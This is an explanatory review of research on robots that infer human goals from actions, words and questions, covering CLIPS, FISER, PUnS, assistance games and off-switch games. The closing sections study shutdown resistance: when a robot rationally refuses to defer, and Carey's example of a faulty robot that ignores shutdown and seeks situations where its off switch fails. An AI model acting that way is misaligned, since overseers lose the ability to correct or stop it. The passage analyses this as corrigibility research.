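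People often leave things out of instructions because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who has been putting books into a box and asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot has to use the person's earlier actions to work out that they mean a book.

Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, present a system called CLIPS that combines both kinds of evidence. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the robot, carries out their own part and mentions some of the steps aloud. This gives

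P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

CLIPS computes the likelihood of the actions by inverse planning. For the words, it considers short commands that summarise important steps of the plan, and a language model scores how likely a person would be to express each command in those words. If the actions favour one goal by 2 to 1 and the words favour it by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1. CLIPS does not count the robot's own actions as evidence. Otherwise, a robot that had stood still might conclude that the person didn't need its help.

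The researchers wrote 30 problems set in a maze with doors, keys and four gems, and 25 in a simulated home. In one maze problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three. In one of the household problems, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the robot has to infer that it should bring three of each. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal:

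| Evidence | Maze | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

For the maze, the figure was 67% for human judges and 29% for GPT-4V, an early vision-language model. The comparison is good evidence that actions and words complement each other, at least in problems designed to be ambiguous. CLIPS checks every possible goal, so it would need a different search method for a longer list of goals.

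Wan and colleagues use neural networks instead of a planner. Their method, FISER, first predicts what the person is asking for and only then chooses the robot's actions. They tested it on HandMeThat, a set of text-based household tasks with four levels of difficulty. Level 1 instructions are clear, level 2 requires the person's earlier actions, level 3 also requires reasoning about why the person chose those words, and level 4 remains ambiguous even with all the evidence. These are the success rates:

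| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo, actions directly | GPT-4 Turbo, request first | Small network, actions directly | Small network, request first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% |

Inferring the request first helped both models whenever the instruction was ambiguous. The small network, with about five million parameters, was trained on this benchmark, so it could learn which goals the benchmark's simulated people tend to have. That probably explains how it beat real people on levels 3 and 4, and the advantage may not hold in a real home. When the network also predicted the person's wider plan, its success rate rose to 51% on level 4 but fell to 72% on level 1.

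### Choosing what to ask

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds questions to actions and words. It measures the robot's uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ P(goal) × log₂ P(goal)

Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain goal has none. For each possible answer to a question, the robot calculates how much entropy would remain, then averages over the answers according to their probability. The value of the question is the expected drop:

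value = H − Σ P(answer) × H(goals after that answer)

The same formula can compare questions with extra demonstrations. Suppose the goals "store and cook" and "cook only" are equally likely. A cook with the first goal always stores the box, while a cook with the second stores it half the time if it is in the way and one time in ten if it isn't.

| Request | Expected drop in entropy |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the bowl should go on the stove | 0 bits |
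| Ask for another demonstration in the same kitchen | 0.31 bits |
| Ask for a demonstration with the box out of the way | 0.76 bits |
| Ask whether the box should go into storage, if the answer is always right | 1 bit |
| Ask the same question, if one answer in ten is wrong | 0.53 bits |

A direct question is best if the cook understands it and answers accurately. If the cook is distracted and sometimes just says yes, the new demonstration may be worth the extra effort.

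The robot in the 2025 system asks a question whenever the entropy over possible goals exceeds a threshold based on how disruptive the interruption would be. This rule can lead to unnecessary questions. If the box is already in storage, the entropy over the two goals is still 1 bit, but both goals lead to the same plan, so the robot has no reason to ask.

People may also need to know what a question is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot identifies the features of a task that its training data covered poorly. For example, the data may show clearly how to treat a laptop but not how far to stay from a person. The robot tells the user that it is unsure about the distance, then asks them to choose between two movements that differ only in distance. Marking objects during a demonstration serves a similar purpose, but the user must know in advance what the robot will misunderstand.

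A robot can also learn more by changing what the person does next. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot tends to take actions that would help with almost any goal, which leaves the person with actions that serve only a few. If every dish on a menu needs chopped onions, the robot can chop them, and the person's next step will be better evidence of which dish they are making. The same approach can reveal that the person has switched to another dish. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* argues that only maximising the expected change in the robot's beliefs can work badly, because the robot may keep exploring situations it is unsure about but that are unlikely to reveal the goal.

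### Plans that satisfy several goals

Sometimes a robot can act well without finding out which goal is right. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* scores several programs but acts only on the best one, which throws away information about the others. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, keep the whole set of candidate goals, written in temporal logic, together with their probabilities. A plan scores +1 for each goal it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. They propose four ways to combine these scores:

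- Most likely: use only the score for the most probable goal.
- Maximum coverage: add up the scores for all the goals, ignoring their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: multiply each score by the probability of its goal, then add them up.
- Chance constrained: do the same, but only for the most probable goals, adding goals until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable risk.

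A table-setting example in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) has a plate, a bowl and a fork. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person requires only that the bowl be on the table, and a 30% chance that they require the plate first and then the bowl. Neither goal allows the fork.

| Plan | Bowl only (70%) | Plate, then bowl (30%) | Minimum-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
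| Put down the bowl | +1 | −1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Put down the bowl, then the plate | +1 | −1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Put down the plate, then the bowl | +1 | +1 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 |

A robot that considers only the most probable goal may leave out the plate and would then fail 30% of the time. The safest plan is the one for the less probable goal, because it satisfies both goals.

The choice of rule matters more when goals conflict. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, three goals have probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%, and a plan can satisfy either the first two or the third. Maximum coverage picks the first two and is wrong 80% of the time, while minimum regret picks the third.

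They tested three of the rules on a robot arm that set a dinner table with eight objects. The group's earlier method for inferring temporal-logic formulas produced 25 candidate goals from 30 human demonstrations. The true goal was only the fourth most probable, and the most probable one lacked a rule about the order for stacking the dishes.

| Rule | Goals considered | Failures in 20 robot runs | Failures in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders used in simulation |
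|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

Considering just three goals prevented almost all the failures. Considering all 25 prevented a few more, but the robot used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders, and the planning problem became much larger.

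These rules ignore effort. Storing the cracker box satisfies both "store and cook" and "cook only", so a robot that minimises regret will always store it, even if there is only a 1% chance that the person wants that. The robot could instead weigh the effort of storing the box against the inconvenience of leaving it out. If carrying the box takes 3 units of effort, and leaving it out when the person wants it stored causes 10 units of inconvenience on the same scale, the trip is worthwhile only if the probability that they want it stored is above 30%.

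CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost in this way. When someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. But it calculates the cost as if all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next action, so it assigns no value to gaining information. For future work, Tan and colleagues suggest planning ahead for what the robot might learn, including from questions.

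### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine teaching, learning and acting in a single problem, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

Only the person knows θ, which describes what they want. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the person acts. The solution is the pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, with the highest expected total reward. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is an explicit objective.

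A demonstrator who acts as efficiently as possible is not always the best teacher. In one example, a person makes two office supplies and then a robot makes more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person earns most on their own turn by making two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they earn only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

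Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and found that the person teaches the robot in the solutions to larger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Working with a simulated person on structures it had not seen in training, the assistant contributed about 27% of the goal structure. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for both players to learn near-optimal policies through repeated interaction.

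Uncertainty about the goal can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose it is considering throwing away an old box of crackers. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20:

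| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Wait for the person's decision | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person to decide whether to stop the robot is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly. It is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person stops the robot only when the action would be bad.

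The advantage of waiting shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should act at once when e is above 1/3. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if there is any chance the person will make a mistake. Refusing to defer to a person can be sensible. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off during a trip. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the robot each have only some of the relevant information. The robot may then have reason to think the person would stop it by mistake.

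*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people may not have a single utility function, because some of their values can't be measured on a common scale. An assistance game can't represent this possibility, since it assumes that a person has a utility function and only represents doubt about which one.

The main objection is that deference depends on the robot being uncertain about the right things. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus. These robots value the risky option at 2 or 54, so they take it whatever the person says. In half of these cases the true value is −50, which lowers the average result across all robots by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain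 is 2.

An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the robot expects the risky option to be better for every possible θ. Programming it to obey every shutdown command restores a positive average of 0.9. But the faulty robot then has a reason to avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something engineers can check, such as one small piece of verified code, rather than on the robot's whole model of human goals being correct.
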